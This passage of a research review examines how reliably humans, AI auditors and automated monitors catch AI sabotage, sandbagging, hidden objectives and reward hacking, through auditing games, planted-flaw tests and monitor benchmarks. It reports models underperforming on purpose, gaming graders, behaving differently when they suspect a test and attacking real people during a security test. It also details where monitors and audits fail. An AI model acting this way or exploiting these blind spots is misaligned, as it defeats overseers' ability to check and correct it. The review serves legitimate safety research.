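Shenoy and colleagues also gave the records to nine AI models. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified a flaw 32% of the time, compared with 17% for people when every flaw counts equally. GPT-6 Astra did so 26% of the time, though its AUROC was slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1's (0.74 compared with 0.73).

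These models are probably better than the human auditors at identifying flaws, and possibly at telling sabotaged records from honest ones. But with only ten projects, the 95% intervals for all of these differences include zero. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate people from machines, because most of the human auditors had AI-written audits to consult and could run experiments, while the AI auditors couldn't run any. However, the human auditors couldn't use Fable 5.1 or Astra, which came out after the cutoff for their AI tools.

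The human auditors did no better on average than the AI audits they had received. With half credit for partial identifications, the humans scored 25% on major flaws and 18% on minor ones, while the Opus 4.8 audits scored 28% and 20%. So a person who checks an AI's audit for 90 minutes doesn't necessarily add anything to it. Humans did fully identify one flaw that no AI model even partly identified, and GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no human did. Five of the 17 major flaws were not found by any human or AI.

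If sabotage were rare, most alarms at an AUROC of 0.73 would still be false. For both the AI and human auditors, confidence in a guess only weakly predicted whether it matched a planted flaw.

### When checking makes people surer of a wrong answer

Testers can also ask an AI system questions that have an answer key, let it make its own mistakes instead of planting them, and see whether people notice. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that used this approach. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

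In the first experiment, 192 participants each answered four difficult two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and answered again. The questions were chosen so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four.

Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all its answers. They moved toward the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, the shift would take someone who was 50% sure of the model's answer to about 82% sure when it was right and 69% sure when it was wrong.

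In the second experiment, participants read long answers from GPT-4, also an OpenAI model, and then researched them online. One group also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues treat this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits existing beliefs. Selection can't explain it, because participants could search for evidence against the AI's answer, and nobody withheld results because of their earlier verdicts. Their confidence also rose while they were researching an answer, rather than over a long run of cases in which they heard only about their successes.

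Rising confidence in wrong answers doesn't prove bias by itself. A fair-minded researcher will sometimes find misleading support for a wrong answer and reasonably become surer of it. People may also defer to a machine because they assume it knows best (automation bias). Better evidence comes from the first experiment, in which half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. These participants moved less toward the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if the others had paid too little attention to the opposing case. But reading both arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

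Confirmation bias could also spoil a recheck of randomly chosen transcripts that passed review. If the reviewers start from the AI's own account of what it did, they may become surer of that account the longer they look, and the team will undercount the problems the first review missed.

### How well planted flaws stand in for real ones

A planted-flaw test gives an unbiased detection rate for the flaws the tester planted, but other flaws may be easier or harder to find. One researcher created all 33 flaws in the sabotage experiment, and Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that this researcher is representative. An auditor who did several audits could also have learned the researcher's habits. Another saboteur, or an AI system, might corrupt research in different ways, and accidental mistakes might be easier to spot because nobody is trying to hide them.

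Selection bias can also come from the people who plant the flaws, because they can only plant kinds of bad behavior that they have thought of. If they take their ideas from behavior that overseers caught in the past, the test will contain few of the kinds that overseers have always missed, and the measured detection rate will be too high. Recchia and colleagues avoided this by using mistakes that an AI made naturally, but this method only works for questions with known answers.

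The saboteur in the experiment also could not choose which projects to sabotage. A real one could sabotage only when it expected to succeed and otherwise do honest work. Before seeing the audit results, the expert rated how easy most of the attacks would be to catch. No human or AI auditor even partly identified any of the flaws in the two attacks rated hardest. So auditors might find even fewer of the flaws planted by a saboteur that could choose. However, the auditors' general suspicion was no lower for these two attacks than for the others, and two is a very small sample.

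Other features of the experiment probably made the auditors' job harder than it would often be in practice. The expert had already done each project honestly and knew the true result before sabotaging it, and a real saboteur might not have that advantage. Each auditor also worked alone for only 90 minutes and received no bonus for catching sabotage.

False alarms are hard to count accurately because the honest records may have contained real mistakes. An auditor who found one and suspected sabotage would be counted as raising a false alarm, even though the research did have a problem. Similarly, a guess that matched no planted flaw might have pointed to a real error. This matters less if the question is whether someone acted dishonestly, but auditors may have been better at finding serious flaws of any kind than these figures indicate.

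The auditors' confidence is even harder to generalize to ordinary work than their detection rate. They knew that about half of the records were sabotaged, so they had good reason to doubt that any given record was honest. A working overseer who has read a thousand transcripts without noticing anything wrong will probably expect the next one to be fine. In the experiment with lifelike masks, far more people reported a mask after hearing that there might be one. The auditors had a stronger warning, which may have made them both more likely to catch sabotage and more cautious about passing a record than overseers who expect almost none of it.

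Godlee's reviewers performed about as well when they didn't know they were in a study, but knowing about a study is a much weaker hint than knowing that half of the cases are bad. A closer test of working overseers would mix a few planted flaws into their normal work without saying which cases were planted, as some companies do by running synthetic test cases through their monitors. The testers could then ask the overseers what share of bad cases they think they catch, and compare the answer with the share of planted cases they flagged. None of the experiments described here did this. In audits of whole models, where the flaw is in the model's training rather than in one piece of its work, auditors are also usually told to expect a flaw.

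## Blinded audits of models trained to misbehave

Auditing a whole model means looking for a fault in how it tends to behave, which may show in only a few of its answers. Researchers can also plant a fault by training a model to have it, then test whether auditors can find it. They call this an auditing game.

One team, the builders, trains a hidden fault into a model and checks that the model really has it. The builders hand the model to a second team, the auditors, without telling them what the fault is. The auditors investigate for a limited time and submit an answer. A referee who knows what the builders did then scores it. (Researchers often call the builders the red team and the auditors the blue team.)

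Blinded auditors have to work out what to look for. Someone who knows that a model secretly favors one country can confirm it with a few questions about that country, but an auditor who doesn't know has to think to ask about it. Blinding also stops auditors from adjusting their methods until they get the answer they already know.

In some games, the builders also include decoy models that were not trained to misbehave, so that the referee can count false alarms as well as misses.

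### Four teams and one faulty model

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that secretly tried to get high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader's scoring was mistaken. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected this objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's training data.

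This is good evidence that blinded auditors can sometimes find a hidden fault, but weaker evidence about what they need to find it. Training data can contain direct clues to what a model has learned, and outside auditors often can't see it. The failure of the team that worked without the data may therefore be the most relevant result for outside audits. But it was the only team without the data, and it might have failed for other reasons.

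The teams also knew there was something to find, so they had more reason to keep looking than an auditor of an ordinary model would. Because the game had no benign decoys, the three successes out of four don't measure how often these teams would have flagged a benign model as misbehaving.

### The sandbagging game

Developers test a model's capabilities partly to decide what safeguards it needs. A model that deliberately underperforms on these tests is *sandbagging*, and could reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game about sandbagging at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization.

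In each round, three or four builders prepared five models, some sandbagging and some benign. They had to prove that each sandbagging model could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when they gave it a secret signal. Each benign model had to score within 5 points of the model it was built from. Three or four auditors then estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging, overall and on particular tests.

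To win outright, the auditors had to put the overall probability at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every benign one. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

The teams first played a practice round, in which the builders made only a token effort to win. The real round used five new models and had two phases. In the first, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they could also train the models further and watch how their scores changed.

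| | Practice round | Real round, first phase | Real round, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours allowed | 40 | 160 | 80 |
| Sandbagging models flagged | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Benign models flagged | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Someone who passed all five models in the real round without examining them would have classified three correctly.

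### What the practice round taught

Reading transcripts and trying different prompts had mostly worked during practice. The auditors relied on the same methods in the first phase of the real round and did far worse, despite having four times as many hours.

The whole drop from four correct answers to one came from the benign models. In the practice round, these were ordinary public models that the builders hadn't changed. In the real round, two of the three had odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, which the auditors mistook for evidence that the models had been trained to misbehave. After the practice round, the auditors could have truthfully said that they had never accused a benign model, but they had audited only three, none of which had given them much reason for suspicion.

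The practice round may also have given the auditors the wrong impression of their detection rate. One of the two sandbagging models sometimes made mistakes that looked deliberate, and reading transcripts was a good way to catch them. In the real round, the auditors found no suspicious behavior in a sandbagging model called Cedar.

Selective feedback can't explain this, because the auditors learned all the answers after the practice round, including the one they had missed. But the practice cases were easy, and an overseer who learns of every miss on an easy test can still overestimate their skill.

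The false alarms show that ordinary behavior can look suspicious. The auditors were 95% sure that a benign model called Yew was sandbagging, partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of a weaker model, altered only to look larger. The auditors had the original for comparison and knew it was benign. But they expected a larger model to be more capable, so they found the same weaknesses suspicious in Yew.

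An AI agent that read transcripts for the auditors made a similar mistake about Baobab, another benign model. Baobab had scored 49.9% on a set of hard science questions, and the agent suggested that a score so close to 50% might be a deliberate attempt to seem neither weak nor strong. A much higher or lower score could presumably have looked suspicious too.

### How confident the auditors were

The auditors' overall probabilities allow a rough check on their confidence.

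| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Probability of sandbagging, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The Brier score for these answers is 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Taken at face value, these scores show that the auditors were badly overconfident, far more so than the people who audited sabotaged research.

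However, Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their probabilities in order to win, and the figures support this. In the first phase, four of the five are just above the 90% that the rules required for an accusation. In the second, two are just below the 50% limit for clearing a model. One of those two is the 49% probability that Maple was sandbagging at all, but the auditors gave a 60% probability that it was sandbagging on tic-tac-toe, so the two estimates can't both be sincere. The figures for Oak contain the same contradiction.

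The game's rules did not require the auditors to trust Cedar as much as they did. They could have cleared it with any figure up to 50%, but they chose 25% and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." In a real audit, following this advice would have meant approving a sandbagging model and blocking three sound ones. This is the game's clearest sign of misplaced confidence, though it is only one verdict by one team.

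Even the correct verdict on Oak in the first phase was partly luck. The auditors put the probability that Oak was sandbagging at 75% on a set of computer security challenges, the only tasks where it was, and at 92% on a set of reasoning problems, where it wasn't. This mistake doesn't show up in a score based only on whether the verdict on each model was correct.

The auditors also had better evidence about Cedar than they used. They had built *probes*, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But probes had also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the auditors couldn't confirm that the high scores reflected deception, so they gave the scores little weight. This was reasonable given what they knew, but it left them relying on methods that had worked on easier models.

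### Training the models to do their best

In the second phase, the auditors trained a model on a single correct answer to a test and checked whether its score jumped. They expected a sandbagging model to gain more than a benign one, because it already has the ability and needs little training to use it. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors became 96% sure that it was sandbagging.

Training sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the science questions, so the auditors kept accusing it. They ran out of time before they could train Yew, or train Oak on the security challenges. They withdrew their accusation against Oak, which was correct, because they had no new evidence for it.

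The same training restored every sandbagging model's full performance on the test, whether or not auditors could have identified the model as sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging rather than rely on anyone to detect it. They caution that these models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag without being deliberately trained to. If the method holds up, developers could measure a model's abilities fairly even when auditors can't tell whether it is sandbagging.

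### What works once the answers are known

After the game, the two teams tried other methods together, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that these results aren't strong evidence that the auditors could have won with those methods.

A method that ranks the five models by suspicion at random has a 1 in 10 chance of putting both sandbagging models at the top. If researchers try ten such methods independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will do so. Researchers who know the answers will notice that method and may conclude that it works. Blinded auditors would have ten conflicting rankings and no way to choose between them.

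Knowing the answer also changes how people interpret evidence. One method used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. In the sandbagging models, it found features related to hedging, refusals and programming errors, which seem incriminating in a model known to sandbag. But in the ordinary model they were made from, the most active feature during tests concerned refusing unethical requests. Taylor and colleagues note that auditors might have taken this for evidence of sandbagging too.

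Their claim about Oak deserves more trust. When they later trained it on one example from the security challenges, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have persuaded the auditors to flag it. The auditors had chosen this method before they knew the answers but ran out of time. More time would also have produced more misleading results, because the same kind of training brought most of the models close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe.

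An overseer who reviews a missed case, knowing what went wrong, may find several warning signs in the transcript and conclude too readily that they would catch the next one. To test that, they would have to look for the same signs in a mix of bad and acceptable transcripts without knowing which are which.

### Automated auditors and different kinds of fault

A game with human auditors takes weeks of work, and the same people can't play again once they know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start afresh each time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess when asked.

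The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the models had learned the behavior and how strongly they had been trained not to confess it. On the easiest type, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on average. On the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess, it succeeded 22.2% of the time. The best tool raised the agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but on the hardest type no tool raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it.

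The agent's success also depended on the kind of behavior. Without extra tools, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to agree with users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Behaviors that appear in ordinary conversation, such as flattery, were generally easy to find. A bias against regulating AI was much harder to find because it appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Even on the easiest type of model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 audits without extra tools, and in up to 15 with the right ones.

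An auditor who had practised only on the easiest type could therefore put too much faith in a clean result. Suppose that 20% of models have a hidden fault and that the auditor never accuses a sound model. If the auditor catches 51.3% of faulty models, a model that passes still has about an 11% chance of being faulty. If the auditor catches only 22.2%, that chance is about 16%. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly warn that testing tools on one type of model can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder types. Nobody knows which type is most like the faulty models that developers might produce by accident.

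A tool called Petri gave the agent a selected sample of the model's behavior. It ran 106 prepared scenarios and saved the 50 transcripts it rated most concerning or bizarre, along with summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents without the tool. They found the tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 audits, compared with 17 without the tool, but found the concern for animals in 37, compared with 60. Their overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so the choice of scenarios may have mattered more than the filtering. Either way, the agents relied on the sample when they would often have done better gathering their own evidence.

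The agents often failed to identify a behavior even after seeing evidence of it. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery and reported the wrong behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a theory about a model is easy compared with coming up with the right one.

These success rates measure the agent's skill but not its confidence, because it didn't report how sure it was of its guesses. Every model had a hidden behavior, so the agent had no chance to wrongly accuse a model without one, and an audit with nine wrong guesses still counted as a success if the tenth was right. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5, so the differences between types of model and behavior are more informative than the overall success rate.

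### How far the games can be trusted

The sandbagging game was too small to measure a detection rate. Catching one of two sandbagging models is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The builders made both sandbagging models in the real round from the same original model. The results come from a single group of auditors working to a deadline, so nobody knows whether another group would have done better. Taylor and colleagues say that such games are better for revealing how methods fail than for estimating how often they fail.

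AuditBench has many more audits, but Sheshadri and colleagues' main results also come from one original model. Repeating the audits gives more precise estimates of the agent's success rates on these 14 behaviors without showing how it would do on others.

In all of these games, people planted the faults deliberately, which could make them easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model in one narrow behavior may leave clearer traces inside it than a fault that develops gradually. But the builders in the sandbagging game trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A real sandbagging model might have to work out when to underperform, and an auditor could catch it by reading that reasoning. But it might also adapt to the audit in ways these models couldn't.

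### Models that suspect a test

An audit can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being audited. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

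In the worst case, a model's suspicion that it is being tested could make a clean result nearly uninformative. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of episodes when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it never suspects a test, even a perfect auditor has only a 0.6% chance of seeing no bad behavior in 100 episodes. If it suspects a test in 96% of episodes, the chance is 82%, because the model usually doesn't misbehave in any of the 100.

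A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better as a result, though. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, where an automated judge found strong signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

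*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its behavior. Telling it what the test was for did change its behavior, and naming the wrong purpose changed it in the opposite direction. All six models also did worse on safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can make a model look worse than it is.

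peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line hinted at what the benchmark measured as well as announcing a test, which may be why it had an effect. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, an auditor could be right about everything a model did in a test and still be wrong about how it will behave in use.

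Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) studied an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

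## Tests of automated graders and monitors

An auditor investigates a whole model, but a grader or monitor usually judges one transcript at a time. Researchers can therefore test it on thousands of transcripts that someone has already labeled as bad or acceptable. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) shows a typical setup. METR gave AI agents software tasks and, in some runs, a side task. It kept the side task's instructions out of the transcripts. The monitor scored each transcript from 0 to 1, and METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the innocent runs.

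METR knew which runs had a side task because it had assigned the side tasks. Researchers who want to test a monitor on bad behavior that nobody asked for first have to find examples of it.

### Where the labels come from

METR's *MALT* (2025) is a collection of 10,919 transcripts for testing monitors. It includes 103 runs of unprompted reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring. In one run, METR asked for a faster training script, and the AI passed off the original model as the newly trained one.

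METR found these runs by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack," and having AI models classify some transcripts. People reviewed every reward-hacking run before METR included it. This review removes false alarms but can't add hacks that the search missed. If a model cheated, got a plausible score and used none of the words METR searched for, its run could easily be missing from the 103.

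The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs, they caught roughly 80% to 90% of the bad ones. This is good evidence that they catch the sort of cheating METR could find in its search.

METR looked for natural cases of sandbagging for its MALT dataset and found none, so it told models to sandbag and used those runs instead. It warns that these examples are often obvious, and that a high score on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. Another 8,229 runs are only presumed benign, and METR expects about 6% of those labels (around 490) to be wrong. It leaves out all 8,229 runs when it scores monitors, so any bad behavior in them doesn't count as a miss.

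Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, relied more heavily on an AI model to find their examples. They built HackBench, which tests whether monitors can point to the exact commands where an AI research agent cheated. To find natural hacks, they had GPT-5.6 Sol screen transcripts, then had people audit what it found, which left 41 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the monitors they tested, and the test was unlikely to include hacks it couldn't recognize.

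The screening can't have helped the model much, because at least two other models did better. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. Li and colleagues had also planted the hacks in the other 128 transcripts themselves, which limited any advantage from the screening. But every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent.

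A commenter on *Building black box scheming monitors* raised the concern that if AI monitors label the project's test cases, other AI monitors will probably give high scores to the same cases. One of the project's researchers agreed in general. According to *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), the lack of fully verifiable labels is a central challenge in evaluating monitors.

Selection can also affect how researchers write a grader's instructions. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, researchers tried their instructions on 100 random runs and rewrote them after spot-checking cases the grader had flagged as severe. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol take a skeptical second look at severe cases. Both steps mostly correct false alarms. The step that could reveal misses was comparing the grader's results with a small set of transcripts the researchers had labeled by hand.

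### A test made of past catches

Suppose a company's logs contain 200 bad transcripts, half blatant and half subtle. Its old monitor caught 90 blatant ones and 10 subtle ones. Staff confirm these 100 catches and use them to test two possible replacements. Monitor A catches 95% of blatant cases and 15% of subtle ones. Monitor B catches 70% of blatant cases and 60% of subtle ones.

| | Detection rate on the 100 past catches | Detection rate on all 200 bad transcripts |
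|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 100% | 50% |
| Monitor A | 87% | 55% |
| Monitor B | 69% | 65% |

The test mostly measures how well each new monitor agrees with the old one, so the company would choose A, although B catches more bad transcripts. It would also think that A misses about one in eight, when A misses almost half.

The acceptable examples can make this worse. If staff take them from transcripts that the old monitor passed, the examples will include the 100 misses, wrongly labeled acceptable. Monitor B would flag about 61 of these misses and A about 23, and the company would count all of those flags as false alarms. METR avoids this by scoring monitors only on runs that people have reviewed.

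Adding more graders doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 AI models check a set of labels, some of which were invalid. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels. If a team sent human reviewers only the labels the models disagreed on, the reviewers would never see that 26%.

### High averages and hard cases

Even with correct labels, a test can overstate a monitor's skill if most cases are easy. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-hacking examples from eleven public datasets and tested six AI models on six of those datasets, including MALT. The best AUROC was 0.962. But for the four strongest models tested on all six datasets, the detection rate was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two that cover agents using tools over many steps. Companies' internal monitors usually have to watch this kind of work.

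Quan and colleagues caution that these two datasets differ from the others in several ways, so the number of steps may not be the cause. They also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens (very roughly 25,000 words), while the median HackBench transcript is over a million characters long. These results measure only error, not whether the models or their users expected to do better.

### Behavior that a detector's rules can't represent

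Some automated graders are simple rules, and a rule can work exactly as written but miss the behavior people care about. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) tested this in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* by having AI agents solve school math problems with a faulty calculator. Each call had a 15% chance of returning a plausible wrong number. The researchers recorded both the true value and the returned one, so they could usually tell which the agent used.

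To record whether an agent had checked its work, one detector looked for a repeat of the same calculation. If the calculator returned 29 when the answer was 30, an agent might carry on with 30 without calling the calculator again or mentioning the error. The detector would record no check, even though the agent had recovered.

Depending on the model, these quiet replacements made up between 10% and 85% of the faults where the record showed which value the agent used. The figure was 57% for Claude Opus 4.8. The shares are approximate because Adeniji and colleagues used a list of phrases to decide whether an agent had mentioned the error. Correcting a wrong number is good behavior, so the detector didn't miss misconduct in these cases, but they show that a detector can work as designed and still miss most of what it was built to count.

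The detector also made the opposite mistake, recording a check when an agent was stuck in a loop and repeating itself. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 transcripts (83%). A detector that always answered "no check" would have agreed on 75 (93%), because the reviewer found no real check in those transcripts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29.

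The reviewer had chosen transcripts partly by the detectors' flags and could see the automatic labels. This could have biased the result, so two other people labeled 40 random transcripts without seeing any labels. Their agreement with the detector was no better (kappas of 0.28 and −0.18), and their agreement with each other was only 0.29. The biased selection seems to have made little difference here; people find it hard to say what counts as checking.

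### A convincing false alarm from an empty file

In July 2026, a team testing models for scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals while appearing to comply) described a false alarm that it had nearly based further work on. The team told models in some runs that they were being evaluated and in others that they were in real use, then compared how often the models took a forbidden action. For OpenAI's o1, the two rates differed by 40 percentage points, by far the strongest sign of scheming in the project.

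The team then read the transcripts and found that some of its scenarios began with an output file containing only an empty list. The scoring program checked this file on the model's first turn, before the model had written anything, and recorded a covert violation because the required items were missing. One violation flagged the whole run, whatever the model did later. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false alarms, and o1's difference fell to zero once the team fixed the program.

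The same project also had a detector that missed responses because it counted only secret sabotage. When Claude Opus 4.6 learned that a harmful AI system was about to go into use, the detector recorded a response in 12% of runs, although the model had responded in all of them, usually by objecting openly in its report. The team almost dropped another model from the study because of its low numbers.

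Both failures are measurement errors that more runs wouldn't have fixed. Because of selection, a team is more likely to notice the one that produces a dramatic result, which gives people a reason to read the transcripts. When a detector reports almost nothing, they can easily conclude that the transcripts aren't worth reading.

### AI overseers that reject correct work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied how an AI overseer's judgment changes when the work comes with an account of how it was done. Five AI overseers checked restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half the recommendations were correct. The other half each violated one requirement, and the overseers could always see a customer review that revealed the violation.

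Some recommendations came with no account of the process, some with a short summary, and some with a detailed walkthrough. A fourth version added a claim to have double-checked one requirement. In the flawed recommendations, this claim was false because it named the requirement they violated. Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught 99% to 100% of the flawed recommendations in every version, including the one with the false claim.

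When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, the graders wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 60% of those with a detailed one. With the most elaborate account, the rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Average accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes, a loss of skill and a rise in suspicion. They measured *sensitivity*, which is how well an overseer distinguishes flawed work from correct work, and the *criterion*, which is how much evidence the overseer needs before rejecting something. Sensitivity stayed about the same, but overseers needed less evidence to reject work. The sensitivity estimate is somewhat uncertain because sensitivity is hard to measure when the detection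 rate is almost 100%, but false alarms clearly rose.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake an overseer tends to make, because it counts missed flaws and false alarms together. In a test with equal numbers of flawed and correct items, an overseer that catches 99% of the flawed items but wrongly flags 39% of the correct ones is right 80% of the time. So is one that catches 61% and wrongly flags 1%, even though the first overseer needs to become less suspicious and the second more suspicious.

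In this test, the detailed account cut misses from 1.4% to zero but raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of flawed and correct items, this trade is worthwhile for a safety team only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% of the work were flawed, a miss would have to be at least about 1,500 times as bad.

The overseers also stated their confidence. Qwen3-Next-80B's averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected correct work and 94.9 when it accepted it, so its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B, another open model, was about 16 points less confident when it rejected correct work, so a team could have used its confidence to choose cases for a second look.

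Selection played no part in these mistakes, since Chen and colleagues knew the right answer for every item. Some occurred because the display left out restaurant names. In about 60% of the false alarms under that display, the overseer's output included a statement that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names cut Qwen3-Next-80B's false alarm rate from 96% to 65% with the most elaborate account, but the three open models' rates still rose with the amount of detail. Overseers sometimes treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it.

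The test used only 19 restaurant tasks, and its near-perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how often hidden flaws would be caught. The human auditors of sabotaged research had to find the evidence themselves, and they missed most of the flaws.

### When an AI grader's confidence is useful

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites earlier evidence that AI judges are overconfident, and notes that researchers hadn't tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. TypeSafe trained its commercial model, Jev, to answer questions with calibrated probabilities, so it is supposed to need less correction. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of bad behavior.

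Jev looked well calibrated when results were pooled across benchmarks, with its probabilities differing from the observed frequencies by about 5 percentage points on average. Within individual benchmarks, the median gap was about 17 points, compared with the 7 or so that chance alone would produce. Jev's probabilities were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors partly canceled out in the pooled results.

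Guo and colleagues also measured whether Jev was more confident when it was right. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgment has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Behavior | What counts as bad | AUROC of Jev's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a known grader or reward instead of pursuing the intended goal | 0.878 |
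| Jailbreak | Complying with a harmful request, often one worded to get around the model's safeguards | 0.846 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Giving a wrong answer with high confidence, or answering when the model should decline | 0.575 |
| Social bias | Treating two versions of a request differently, in line with a stereotype, when only gender or race has changed | 0.355 |

For reward hacking and jailbreaks, a team could sensibly have a person review Jev's least confident judgments. For concealed uncertainty, choosing judgments this way would be only slightly better than choosing at random. For social bias, it would be worse than random, because Jev tended to be more confident when it was wrong. The most confident tenth of its social bias judgments all disagreed with the labels.

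Guo and colleagues explain that their general question about social bias didn't match what the labels measured. Almost 90% of the cases were labeled biased, while Jev gave an average probability of 35%. The labels are also doubtful. In one benchmark, the model was instructed to make clear which of two people was more competent, so some difference between them was almost guaranteed. The figure of 0.355 therefore combines Jev's errors with a disagreement about what bias means.

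The researchers found other labeling errors by reading cases where Jev disagreed with the labels. One benchmark, meant to test whether models obeyed instructions hidden in their input, counted a case as bad only if the model both obeyed the hidden instruction and answered it correctly. In 83 of the 89 cases labeled acceptable, the model had obeyed but answered incorrectly. Correcting the labels raised Jev's AUROC for detecting the behavior from 0.23 to 0.98, although only seven acceptable cases then remained.

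Rereading only the cases where Jev and the original grader disagree is an efficient way to find bad labels, but it misses the cases where both make the same mistake.

Labels collected without regard to any grader's verdict avoid this problem. In one set, five people rated each of 1,360 responses to harmful requests. Jev agreed with their typical rating (kappa 0.809) about as well as the benchmark's own AI grader did (0.811). When the two graders disagreed, the human raters agreed with Jev 49% of the time.

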